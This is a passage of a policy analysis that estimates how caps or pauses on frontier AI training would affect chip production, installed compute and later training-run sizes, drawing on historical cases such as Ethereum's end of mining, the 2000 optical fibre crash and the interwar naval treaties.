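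Canaan owns no factories. It told investors in its annual report for 2021 that it had no guaranteed share of its suppliers' capacity, and that a worldwide chip shortage might have reduced what they could make. Because chips were scarce, Canaan could replace customers it lost in one country with buyers elsewhere, as Nvidia did under the export controls.

The way Bitcoin pays miners also helped. The network issues about the same number of bitcoins each day no matter how many machines compete for them. If half the machines stop and the price stays the same, each remaining machine earns about twice as much. The ban therefore gave miners in other countries a strong reason to buy more equipment. A cap on AI training would instead leave developers with spare chips, which would tend to lower the rent other chips could earn.

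The fall in mining income when the price of bitcoin dropped in 2022 did far more damage to chip sales than the loss of the largest mining country. Bitcoin fell from around $55,000 in early May 2021 to below $30,000 in July, then rose to nearly $67,000 in November, just as Canaan's sales were reaching their record. By the middle of 2022 it had dropped to about $18,000. In the last quarter of that year, Canaan sold 76 per cent less computing power than a year earlier, and its revenue fell by 82 per cent (Canaan, 2023).

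### The end of GPU mining on Ethereum

Until 2022, people who mined Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, mostly used graphics cards made for video games. On 15 September 2022, Ethereum's developers switched the network to a system in which holders of the currency, rather than miners, confirm transactions. Every Ethereum miner lost this use for their cards that day, and they could not evade the change, even by moving to another country.

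Miners had been large customers. Peddie, in *Crypto-mining’s half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*, estimated that they and speculators took about a quarter of graphics cards in the first quarter of 2021, or roughly 700,000 high-end and mid-range cards worth about $500 million. He compared the number of cards sold per PC with the usual number:

cards bought by miners ≈ (cards sold per PC − usual cards per PC) × PCs sold

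This method works because dedicated miners buy cards without buying PCs to put them in. But the result depends heavily on the usual number of cards per PC, which had been changing for years, and bots were also buying cards for resale. Miners spent about $15 billion on graphics cards over the whole boom, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Wccftech.

Nvidia's gaming revenue fell by 27 per cent to $9.07 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, according to NVIDIA (2023). Most of the fall came before Ethereum's change. Gaming revenue fell from $3.62 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2022 to $2.04 billion in the next quarter and $1.57 billion in the quarter that included the change. It rose by 16 per cent in the quarter after that. The price of Ethereum's currency had fallen by about 80 per cent from its peak by the middle of 2022, so many miners had presumably stopped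 buying cards months before the network stopped needing them. They had also known for years that the change was coming.

Other causes make the effect of mining hard to isolate. Sales of PC processors in the last quarter of 2022 were about 35 per cent lower than a year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *PC GPU Shipments Drop 35% Year-over-Year in Q4 2022*, so people were buying fewer computers of every kind. TechSpot's *2022 might have been the worst year for desktop dedicated graphics* puts 2022 sales of desktop graphics cards at around 38 million, the lowest on record. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed unsold stock at retailers and other sellers (Display Daily). Nvidia had a similar problem in early 2019, when it reported a 24 per cent fall in quarterly revenue and excess stock after an earlier mining boom (CoinDesk, 2019).

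Nvidia's total revenue stayed level at $27 billion because its data-centre revenue rose by 41 per cent to $15 billion (AIwire's *NVIDIA Announces Financial Results for Fourth Quarter And Fiscal 2023* (2023)). Its inventory doubled in value to $5.2 billion, so it was making or buying more than it could sell. It still increased its research and development spending by 39 per cent. The next year, its total revenue more than doubled as AI companies bought its chips. Gaming revenue did not pass its earlier peak until fiscal 2026.

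Nvidia shifted production to a different product, and some miners also changed what they sold. CoreWeave, which began by mining Ethereum, became one of the largest companies that rent out AI chips. But the AI boom that replaced Nvidia's lost sales was unrelated to the end of mining. If Ethereum had ended mining two years earlier, Nvidia would have had to rely on gamers to buy the cards.

### Optical networks after 2000

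In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies laid far more optical fibre than they could use. Internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but many of these companies believed a claim, associated with the carrier WorldCom, that it was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. When investors stopped lending to them, orders for fibre and optical equipment collapsed.

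World demand for optical fibre roughly halved between 2001 and 2003. Corning, the largest fibre maker, had made about 70 per cent of its sales to the telecommunications industry. Those sales fell from about $5 billion in 2000 to $1.6 billion in 2002. Annual sales at JDS Uniphase, which made the lasers and other parts that send light through fibre, fell from $3.2 billion to less than $0.7 billion in two years. Neither company had other customers who could buy nearly as much of these products, so production fell.

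Investment fell further than sales. Corning cut its capital spending by about 80 per cent in a single year, from $1.8 billion in 2001 to less than $0.4 billion in 2002, but it cut research spending by only about a fifth. Even so, network links improved more slowly. When the crash came, suppliers had nearly finished systems that sent 40 gigabits per second on each wavelength of light, but carriers didn't install many of them until the second half of the decade. They had little reason to pay for faster equipment while so much of their fibre was idle.

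The research firm TeleGeography estimated in 2002 that carriers were using only 2.7 per cent of installed fibre. If traffic doubled every year and nothing else changed, the time to fill the rest would be

log₂(1 ÷ 0.027) ≈ 5.2 years

World demand for new fibre regained its 2001 level in about 2006 or 2007, close to this estimate. The match is partly luck, because engineers kept finding ways to send more data down each fibre, which made the surplus last longer on some routes, and much of the new demand came from connecting homes, where the old long-distance fibre was no use. Companies did eventually use the surplus. By 2005 Google was looking for unused fibre to connect its data centres, and companies that bought such fibre cheaply could carry far more traffic than they could have afforded at 2000 prices.

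The unused fibre therefore helped later users but held back fibre suppliers for years. Unused AI chips would probably affect both groups less, because chips lose much of their value within several years, while installed fibre stays useful for decades.

### Memory chips in 2022 and 2023

The memory downturn affected the three companies that now make nearly all HBM. During the pandemic people bought many phones and PCs, and memory makers expanded to supply them. In 2022 phone shipments fell by about 11 per cent and PC shipments by about 16 per cent. If phones used 40 per cent of ordinary computer memory and PCs 15 per cent, these falls would have removed only about 7 per cent of demand.

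The effect on suppliers was much larger. Device makers already had plenty of memory in stock and used that before ordering more. Memory makers had already paid for their factories, so they kept running them as prices fell. Micron's annual revenue fell by about half, from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion, mostly because prices collapsed, while the amount of memory it sold changed much less.

Investment fell before much of the production did. In October 2022 SK Hynix announced that it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half. Micron reduced its capital spending from about $12 billion to about $7 billion, and by the middle of 2023 it was starting nearly 30 per cent fewer wafers. Samsung kept its investment roughly level and didn't announce a production cut until April 2023. A supplier with enough money can evidently keep investing through a downturn, in the hope of gaining customers when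 demand returns.

SK Hynix's M15X factory in South Korea shows how a cut delays later supply. When the company announced the factory in September 2022, it planned to finish construction in early 2025. The downturn pushed that target back by most of a year, to November 2025, and changed what the factory would make. When SK Hynix restarted the project in April 2024, it intended to use the building for the kind of memory that goes into HBM.

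Micron's quarterly revenue reached a new record in late 2024, ten quarters after its previous record. Much of the recovery came from AI. SK Hynix had protected its spending on HBM while cutting other projects, so AI demand kept investment from falling further during the downturn. A restriction on AI would remove orders for HBM, the part of the business that memory makers protected last time.

### Battleships under the naval treaties

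In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit the total tonnage of their battleships and to build almost no new ones for ten years. A 1930 treaty signed in London extended the halt to the end of 1936. The treaties limited the ships themselves, so battleship production fell by design. The United States scrapped 11 unfinished battleships and battlecruisers and did not begin another until 1937.

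Navies and shipyards redirected part of the effort to other types of ship. The American navy completed two of its unfinished battlecruisers as the aircraft carriers Lexington and Saratoga, and Japan converted two large hulls into carriers. Several countries also built heavy cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit. The shipyards could use many of the same workers and slipways for these ships, but the ships needed much less heavy armour.

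Makers of heavy armour lost nearly their whole market, since few other customers needed steel plates a foot thick. The American navy's own armour factory in West Virginia stood idle from the early 1920s until about the start of the Second World War. Britain had so little capacity left when it rearmed that in 1938 it ordered more than 10,000 tons of armour from Czechoslovakia. Large gun turrets were also slow to make, so the battleship Vanguard, begun in 1941, used turrets that the Royal Navy had kept from the First World War.

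Some shipyards closed too. William Cramp & Sons in Philadelphia, which had built battleships for the American navy, stopped building ships in 1927 and reopened only in 1940, with government money. In Britain, Beardmore's naval yard at Dalmuir closed in 1930 and Palmers at Jarrow a few years later. The treaties were only part of the reason. Demand for merchant ships had also collapsed, which made the loss of naval orders harder to survive, and British shipbuilders had agreed to buy up and close surplus yards.

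Rebuilding took years even after the limits ended. Britain began the battleship King George V on 1 January 1937 and commissioned it in December 1940. The first new American battleship, North Carolina, was commissioned in April 1941.

Heninger's readers disagreed about whether the later rebuilding was an example of overhang. One pointed out that the United States built only 10 battleships but 141 aircraft carriers during the war. Counting a small escort carrier as 30 per cent of a full-sized one, he calculated that American carrier strength had grown from 7.3 to 61.2, more than eightfold. (The second number includes only the new ships.) He argued that aircraft had improved a great deal while the treaties limited the ships, so a navy that resumed building could become much more powerful than before.

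Heninger then looked at data on the total tonnage of navies, which seemed to show a jump for the United States, and perhaps for Italy, but not for the other great powers. He decided not to rely on the data after talking to Bean, who writes the naval history blog Naval Gazing. The figures mix warships with supply ships and appear to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. Another reader objected that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and that it would not have had more than 30 full-sized carriers in 1945 if there had been neither treaties nor a war.

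The objection is strong. A country that multiplies its military budget will build ships quickly whether or not it paused beforehand, so we can't tell from the wartime numbers how much of the growth was catching up. But the argument about aircraft still holds. Armies and airlines bought aircraft throughout the treaty years and aircraft kept improving, while heavy armour had almost no buyers besides navies and the ability to make it declined.

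### Which cases most resemble a training cap

The table ranks the cases from most to least like a worldwide cap on frontier training runs.

| Case | Use lost, as a share of the supplier's market | Production | Investment | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, 2022 | Up to a quarter of graphics cards in early 2021 | Changed product, from gaming to AI | Nvidia's research spending up 39% | No fall in total annual sales; four years for gaming |
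| China's mining ban, 2021 | 34% to two thirds of Bitcoin mining | Chip sales rose; existing machines moved abroad | Canaan's research spending up 138% | About six months |
| Memory, 2022–2023 | Perhaps 7% of ordinary memory | Fell; Micron started nearly 30% fewer wafers | Down about 40% at Micron, over half planned at SK Hynix | Two and a half years |
| Optical networks, after 2000 | Most orders from telecoms, about 70% of Corning's sales | Fell; fibre demand halved | Down about 80% at Corning | Five to six years |
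| Naval treaties, 1922–1936 | Nearly all heavy armour | Fell for battleships; some yards changed to carriers and cruisers | Yards closed and armour plants stood idle | Four years from the end of the limits to the first new battleship |

When Ethereum ended mining in 2022, it eliminated one use of a general-purpose chip everywhere at once and left every other use alone, as a training cap would. The main difference is that Nvidia had too much stock in 2022, whereas AI chip suppliers had more orders than they could fill in 2026. A cap imposed during such a shortage should therefore hurt sales less than the end of mining did.

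China's ban on cryptocurrency mining resembles a training cap because the government stopped one use of the chips during a shortage and left the owners with working machines. But miners could keep mining in another country, so the ban is more like a training cap adopted by one country alone. It is still a closer comparison than the memory downturn, which no rule caused. The memory makers' experience is a better guide to what happens once orders drop below capacity, since some of the same companies would have to decide whether to keep building under a training cap.

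The optical crash is more like a halt to all capability research than a cap. Carriers lost confidence in years of future growth, so suppliers cut their investment. AI companies' investors might lose confidence in the same way if models stopped improving. The naval treaties restricted the product itself and lasted 14 years, so they are a better precedent for a ceiling on the number of AI chips than for a restriction on training. They are also a precedent for what a long ceiling might do to the few companies that can make the most specialised parts.

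## How much computing power would be available when a restriction ended?

If installed compute kept growing at its recent pace through a three-year restriction, the world would have about 16 times as much at the end as at the start. If chip sales fell by half, it would have about twice as much as at the start. No developer could put all of those chips into one training run, but leading developers could still train a much larger model than any that existed before.

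### Resuming or catching up

*Cruxes for overhang*, written by Zach Stein-Perlman for AI Impacts, compares two simplified models of what happens when a company stops doing larger training runs and later starts again. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a three-year pause leaves the company three years behind where it would have been. In the other, the company quickly catches up to where it would have been without the pause.

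Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it had identified, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If a three-year pause had begun after that run, a company that resumed at the old growth rate would start from about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, while one that caught up with the earlier trend would use 125 times as much, about 6 × 10²⁸.

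Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere between the two models but doesn't know where. He suggests asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model of the same size would have been if trained in 2018. If it would have been much weaker, a developer needs more than chips to catch up. The answer also matters to a leading company that pauses alone, which may recover its lead if catching up is easy but loses it if progress merely resumes.

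A jump also requires the restriction to end suddenly or fail. A law might expire without renewal, or a court might strike it down. A government might repeal it because people had become less worried about AI or a rival country had made an alarming advance. If the ceiling rose gradually instead, developers could use their spare chips only in steps.

Developers might also evade the rule by moving abroad or by hiding their training runs. Hiding them gets easier as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If it falls by a factor of 3.5, near the bottom of that range, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train when the restriction began would take about 2.3 × 10²⁴ three years later. A cluster of 750 H100s can perform that many operations in 90 days, and inspectors would find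 it much harder to spot than a cluster of 30,000.

### Does a pause weaken every input?

Opponents of the overhang argument reply that developers need more than chips. Like Heninger, they expect a pause to deter investors and recruits as well as reduce orders to suppliers. When the pause ended, developers would be short of several things at once and would have to do some of the missing work in sequence.

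They add that spare hardware does harm only if it lets developers advance faster after the restriction than they would have without one. Many people who worry about overhang want time to study each new level of model before the next one arrives. If catching up took as long as the progress it replaced, they would still have that time.

Others reply that this argument applies to a pause on nearly all AI work. If only the largest training runs were capped, they say, researchers could still improve algorithms and customers would keep paying for inference. Such a cap might even attract investment, since smaller developers could catch up while the leaders were held back. One sceptic guessed that a pause would deter people from entering the field only if it lasted at least five years and they expected it to continue.

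The estimates of chip use support this answer for a cap, because final training runs probably take only 3 to 7 per cent of the world's AI computing. But a cap would also reduce demand indirectly. AI Impacts lists several ways better models lead to still better ones: they bring in revenue, attract investors and staff, produce useful data and speed up research. A cap that slowed model improvement would weaken all of these effects, making a full recovery less likely than the size of the chip stock alone suggests.

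The two sides also disagree about what a chip shortage means. Opponents of the overhang argument take it as evidence that manufacturers expand cautiously even in a boom, and would expand less if their biggest customers paused. They may be right about a long halt. Under a cap, however, a shortage makes overhang more likely, because factories keep running at full capacity as long as orders exceed what they can make.

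### An estimate of a 32,000-fold jump

One online commenter estimated how much larger a training run could be after a three-year pause:

4³ (hardware) × 4³ (algorithms) × 2³ (spending) = 64 × 64 × 8 ≈ 32,000

For the hardware figure, the commenter assumed that Nvidia would release three generations of chips in three years, each four times better than the last. The fourfold gain was based on the RTX 4090, which was about four times better at inference than its predecessor. The commenter also assumed that algorithms would improve at least as fast, and that spending on the largest run would double each year, although it has historically tripled.

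Nvidia has released a new generation of data-centre chips about every two years, so three years is enough for one or two generations. The commenter also asked what a billion dollars would buy, and newer chips cost more. Epoch AI found that computing performance per dollar spent on AI chips rose by about 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025 (90 per cent interval 36 to 66). At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 3.3 over three years rather than 64. Progress was uneven, but even the fastest recent pace, roughly a doubling each year, would give only a factor of 8.

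The figure for algorithms is more reasonable. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that better algorithms multiply the effect of training compute by about 3.5 each year, or 43 over three years. The 95 per cent interval for the yearly figure runs from about 2 to 37, so it is by far the least certain part of the calculation.

The largest cloud companies' capital expenditure has been growing by about 70 per cent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that rate, the budget for the largest training run would grow about 4.9-fold in three years if its share of spending stayed the same.

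| Growth over three years | Commenter's estimate | Estimate from recent trends |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 64 | 3.3 |
| Algorithms | 64 | 43 |
| Spending | 8 | 4.9 |
| All three together | 32,768 | About 700 |

The total of 700 could be too low, because frontier training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have risen 125-fold over three years, and better algorithms would bring the total to about 5,400. But the computing power of new chips has been growing only about 2.5-fold a year, or 16-fold over the same period, so a developer could return to the old trend only by giving its largest run about eight times its previous share of the world's computing power.

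The estimate also assumes that every factor grows as if nothing had been restricted, and more accurate growth rates would not fix that. This assumption is roughly right for hardware under a cap on final training runs. It is wrong for algorithms under a halt to research, and it may be wrong for all three factors if investors lose confidence.

### Installed compute after three years

If installed compute grows by the same factor g each year, then

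installed compute after three years = starting amount × g³

Epoch AI estimates that the stock of computing power roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, it would reach 27 times its starting size after three years. Sales of computing power have recently grown 2.5-fold a year, compared with about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If sales grow at a steady rate for several years, the stock ends up growing at the same rate. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would bring the stock to 15.6 times its starting size after three years, and the 2.6-fold rate in Epoch AI's *AI chips* would bring it to 17.6 times.

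The table starts with 100 units of installed compute. If installed compute was growing 2.5-fold per year, the world had 40 units a year earlier, so suppliers sold 60 units in the year before the restriction.

| What happens during the restriction | Sold in year 1 | Sold in year 2 | Sold in year 3 | Installed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 150 | 375 | 938 | 1,563 |
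| Installed compute doubles each year | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Spending on chips stays at its old level | 89 | 133 | 198 | 520 |
| Installed compute grows 1.3-fold a year | 30 | 39 | 51 | 220 |

The highest growth rate assumes that other customers buy every chip that developers would have used for the forbidden training runs, and that suppliers expand as planned. This could happen under a cap on final training runs. If no customers were waiting and nobody replaced the lost demand, about 1,450 to 1,520 units of computing power would still be available when the cap ended.

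Demand would have to fall much further for installed compute to only double each year. Halting all capability research would remove about a third of planned use, leaving 1,050 units if other demand stays the same. To bring the total down to 800, inference and other uses would also have to fall about a quarter below plan. That could happen if customers lost interest in models that had stopped improving.

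If spending stays flat, installed compute still grows fivefold, because each dollar buys 49 per cent more computing every year. AI 2027 attributes about 1.35-fold annual growth in installed compute to better chips and 1.65-fold to making more of them. A restriction that stopped factories from expanding would remove only the growth from making more chips, unless it also covered chip design.

In the last row, suppliers sell half as much computing power in the first year as in the year before the restriction, and a fifth of what they had planned. A halt to research wouldn't cause a drop this large unless most inference customers also stopped buying new chips, much as telephone companies stopped buying optical equipment after 2000. Installed compute still more than doubles despite the drop in sales.

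### Old chips and chips in storage

These figures assume that no chips wear out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired chips either, because chips last several years and old ones make up a small part of a fast-growing total. If every chip in the example lasted exactly five years, owners would retire 16 units during the restriction. Those units would be 1 per cent of the final stock if sales grew at the recent rate, and 7 per cent if installed compute grew only 1.3-fold a year.

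A shorter chip life would make a big difference only if production slowed. If chips lasted three years, owners would retire all 100 of the original units. Losing 100 of 1,563 units would matter little, but in the slowest case it would leave 120 units instead of 220. Companies often replace working chips with newer ones that do more with the same electricity, so they would probably keep old chips longer if new ones were scarce.

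Chips waiting for installation have the opposite effect. Suppliers had sold chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI thinks only the equivalent of 12 to 16 million was running. Even if factories had stopped making AI chips that day, installed compute would have grown by 25 to 67 per cent as data centres installed what they had already bought.

### Would algorithms keep improving?

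Whitfill and his co-authors built a model of what happens to AI progress when computing grows more slowly. It predicts a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model can complete half the time. In the simplest form of their model,

time horizon ∝ (training compute × algorithmic efficiency)^0.454

They assume that algorithms improve through experiments that need computing, so a slowdown in computing also slows algorithmic progress. If the growth rate of R&D compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. When they also allowed for the work of human researchers, the time horizon's growth rate fell by about 45 per cent instead.

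To test the formula, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within each family use the same algorithms. The time horizon rose with training compute about as the formula predicts, but less steeply for the largest models. They then applied the formula to OpenAI's forecast of its computing power, in which growth slows from about 2028. On that forecast, AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and systems that complete them 80 per cent of the time would arrive seven years later than on the simple trend.

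In the model, AI systems cannot speed up algorithmic research enough to make up for a lack of chips. The model is therefore a poor guide to a restriction that lets companies use their best AI systems to do research.

Researchers also disagree about how much computing power algorithmic research needs. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computing power needed to develop each one. Half of them would have been possible even if nobody had been allowed to use either more than eight H100s or more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

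*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that many improvements save far more computing in large models than in small ones. Frontier developers have seen efficiency improve by a factor of tens of thousands, while developers of small models have gained little more than they did from better hardware. Some improvements look so modest at small scale that researchers may not recognise their value without a large training run.

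Both can be right about the past, because Barnett counts improvements without measuring how much each one contributed. If the half that needed little computing power contributed only a small part of the gains, a strict cap would have slowed progress a lot. But the past may not be a good guide. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers may have developed methods suited to large models because they expected models to keep growing. Under a lasting cap, they would have a reason to look for methods that work well within the limit.

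The same work includes an extreme model that matters for overhang. It can be written as

capability = T × min(A, T)

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Suppose both start at 100, which gives a capability of 10,000. If a cap holds T at 100 while researchers raise A to 1,000, capability doesn't change. When the cap ends and a developer raises T to 1,000, capability jumps to a million. Compute has risen tenfold and capability a hundredfold, because the developer can suddenly use algorithms that had been of no use at the smaller scale. This assumes that researchers could discover those algorithms during the cap, which would be difficult if they can't recognise them without large runs.

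The table combines growth in installed compute with two alternative assumptions about algorithms. The first, following Whitfill and colleagues, is that each 1 per cent increase in computing for experiments raises algorithmic efficiency by 0.95 per cent, a ratio they took from earlier work. The second is that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year however slowly computing grows.

| Yearly growth in installed compute | Installed compute after three years | Effective compute if algorithms depend on computing | Effective compute if they improve 3.5-fold a year |
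|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 16 times | 210 times | 670 times |
| 2-fold | 8 times | 58 times | 340 times |
| 1.3-fold | 2.2 times | 4.6 times | 94 times |

Both assumptions hold only if experiments continue, so the table fits a cap better than a halt. If a halt stopped algorithmic research, effective compute would grow only as much as installed compute. When chip production slows, the effective compute available after a cap depends at least as much on algorithms as on chips. In the bottom row, the choice of assumption changes the result by a factor of 20.

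The length of task that a model can complete, called its time horizon, also rises much less than effective compute. With the exponent of 0.454, a 4.6-fold increase in effective compute doubles the time horizon, a 210-fold increase makes it about 11 times longer, and the commenter's 32,000-fold increase would make it about 110 times longer.

### Turning many chips into one training run

Installed compute is spread among many companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, followed by Google DeepMind with 1.58 million and Anthropic with 1.19 million. About half of OpenAI's chips were for R&D.

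The table shows how much 16-bit arithmetic different groups of chips could do in 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. The last row covers Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Epoch AI has listed as the largest known.

| Chips used for one run | Equivalent in H100s | Operations in 90 days | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips running at the end of 2025 | 12–16 million | 4–5 × 10²⁸ | 75–100 times |
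| All of OpenAI's | 1.74 million | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 11 times |
| OpenAI's R&D chips | 0.87 million | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 5 times |
| The New Carlisle data centre | 0.7 million | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 4 times |

OpenAI could therefore have trained a model with about five times as much compute as Grok 4 without diverting chips from serving customers. This hardware overhang existed without any restriction on training. Developers don't put all of that compute into one training run because they get more from spending most of their R&D compute on experiments.

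If a three-year restriction had begun at that point and OpenAI had kept the same share of the world's chips, its R&D chips at the end of the restriction could have completed a training run about 85 times as large as Grok 4's. This assumes installed compute kept growing at its recent rate of 2.5-fold a year. The run could have been about 43 times as large if compute had doubled each year, and about 12 times as large if it had grown 1.3-fold a year. These are upper limits, because OpenAI would have to stop all its experiments for three months to do the run.

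OpenAI could go further by taking chips from inference, but after three years of restriction its customers would depend on them. It could also rent chips from other companies, though many of those companies would have long contracts with other customers. Those contracts may become less of an obstacle if the largest AI companies use a growing share of the world's AI computing. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of it at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies start with 20 per cent and grow a third faster than the rest of the industry, they will use about 80 per cent within five years. If a restriction ended in 2031, companies able to use their computing for one large run could hold much more of the world's total.

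The chips are also spread across many sites. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* hold an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute, so an average site holds about 0.5 per cent. To use 5 per cent of the world's chips for one training run, a developer would have to link about ten average sites or use a few exceptionally large ones. Moving the chips to a single site would require a new building and power supply, which can take two to three years for the largest projects.

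Computing capacity at the largest sites has been growing faster than total capacity. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. If that continued during a restriction, a developer could fit a very large training run on one site when the restriction ended. But companies build such sites partly to train larger models. Under a low cap, companies buying chips mainly for inference might spread them over more sites and connect their racks with slower networks. They would then have to improve those networks before they could use the chips together for a large training run.

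Engineers would also need practice. AI Impacts argues that a training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the company had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though it doesn't estimate how much better. At each new scale, engineers face more hardware failures and have to find out which methods still work. A company that went straight from Grok 4's scale to a run 85 times larger could waste months of computing on a poor model.

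The company would probably take several smaller steps instead. Three fivefold increases would more than cover a factor of 85. If each took six months, which is a rough guess, the company would get there in a year and a half, compared with almost three years at the old rate of one fivefold increase a year.

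## Which restrictions would slow chip production itself?

Production quotas and limits on chipmaking machines would slow AI chip production directly. A long halt to capability research would probably slow it too, because suppliers would expect fewer orders and build fewer factories. A training cap, a rule about who may buy chips, or one state's ban on new data centres would mostly change where the chips go and how they are used.

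The table assumes that suppliers have more orders than they can fill, as they did in 2026.

| Measure | What changes first | Delay before chip production changes | Main redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute cap | What owners do with their chips | May never change | Inference and experiments |
| Halt to capability research | AI companies' next orders | Several months for output, three years or more for cancelled factories | Inference |
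| Limit on data centres or grid connections | Where buyers can install chips | One to three years, if the limit covers most of the world | Other states and countries, or sites with their own power plants |
| Purchase licences | Who can buy chips | No change unless licensed buyers want fewer chips than suppliers make | Licensed buyers, rented chips and smuggling |
| Production quota | How many chips suppliers may start | Several months, while TSMC finishes wafers it has begun | Phone and PC chips, and factories outside the agreement |
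| Limit on chipmaking machines | How fast capacity grows | About a year | Lines that now make phone and PC chips |

### Limits on training and research

Campaigners and researchers have drafted treaties that would cap training worldwide, such as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to prevent anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until it is safe. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and limit further training of existing models to 10²³ operations. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to approve any run above 10²² operations.

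The draft's main limit on training compute is about one five-hundredth of what xAI used for Grok 4. A single rack of 72 Rubin GPUs could almost reach that limit in 90 days, so developers would have no legal use for a larger training network. The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, which makes it much more like a halt to capability research than a cap on the largest runs. By the earlier estimates, such a halt would cut first-year chip sales by roughly 40 to 50 per cent.

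Nvidia would order fewer wafers, packages and memory stacks once it had used up its commitments, and TSMC would lower its forecast. According to the draft, the halt might need to last for decades, which is long enough to affect every factory chipmakers are now planning.

### Limits on data centres and grid connections

A rule that stops companies from starting new data centres should eventually reduce chip orders, because chips need buildings and electricity. But orders for sites already under construction would continue, and a large data centre takes one to three years to build. Buyers can also store chips for a while. By the end of 2025, suppliers had sold the equivalent of four to eight million more H100s than data centres were running.

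American states have considered such rules because of electricity bills and water use rather than AI safety. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on large data centres, which the governor vetoed in April 2026. By June, legislators had proposed moratoria in at least a dozen other states besides New York (Casper 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*).

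On 4 June 2026, New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on data centres that need 20 megawatts or more. The bill exempted projects that had started construction, according to Mintz's *New York Legislature Passes First-In-The-Nation Data Center Moratorium, Awaiting Governor's Signature* (2026). On 14 July, before the bill reached her, Governor Kathy Hochul announced her own one-year halt, with a higher threshold of 50 megawatts. Her halt would end once the state had finished new environmental standards, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium* (2026). Unless the state finished them early, the halt was still in force in December 2026. It is unclear what happened to the legislature's stricter bill.

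Texas matters more for AI because it is the fastest-growing data-centre market in the United States. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the main Texas grid until they had audited every project in the queue. His order had no end date. The grid operator, ERCOT, postponed the study that would have set how much power the first group of projects could have, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). *How Power Grid Delays Are Reshaping Data Center Deals* (Furman, Zavodnick and Brum, 2026) still cited the order on 9 November, but it is unclear whether the regulators had finished the audit by December.

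On paper, the pause held up a large amount of planned capacity. Companies had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts, about 90 per cent of it for data centres, while the state's record peak demand was 91 gigawatts. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports more than 1,800 projects. Nvidia estimates that 100 megawatts can power 40,000 Rubin GPUs. At that rate, the data centres in the queue could run about 170 million of them, which would have about 35 times the computing power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 combined.

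Developers clearly won't build most of these projects. They can reserve more places than they need, like AI companies that order the same chips from two suppliers. To enter ERCOT's study, most large projects had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is only $5 million for a 100-megawatt site, which has room for 40,000 GPUs. A pause that mainly removed speculative projects would barely affect chip orders.

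The remaining developers could try to avoid the pause. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) said the order might not cover about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, or sites that generate all their own power. Mondaq advised developers in a hurry to consider options outside ERCOT's process. In New York, the data-centre operator Digital Realty told Reuters that the halt would probably push investment out of the state. These are predictions and legal advice, and Digital Realty has an interest in opposing the halt, so they are weak evidence that any project has moved.

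*Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reports that some observers doubted the Texas audits would slow construction much. Industry leaders welcomed the audits, so they probably did not expect a lasting ban.

Rules like New York's could even increase demand for interconnect bandwidth between sites. A 50-megawatt site can power about 20,000 Rubin GPUs. A company that built several sites just below the limit and wanted to train one model across them would need long-distance links that a single large site would not.

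### Licences to buy and use chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would not export large quantities of advanced AI chips to countries that did not meet international safeguards. On its own, the agreement would probably redirect chips to approved countries, as the US export controls did.

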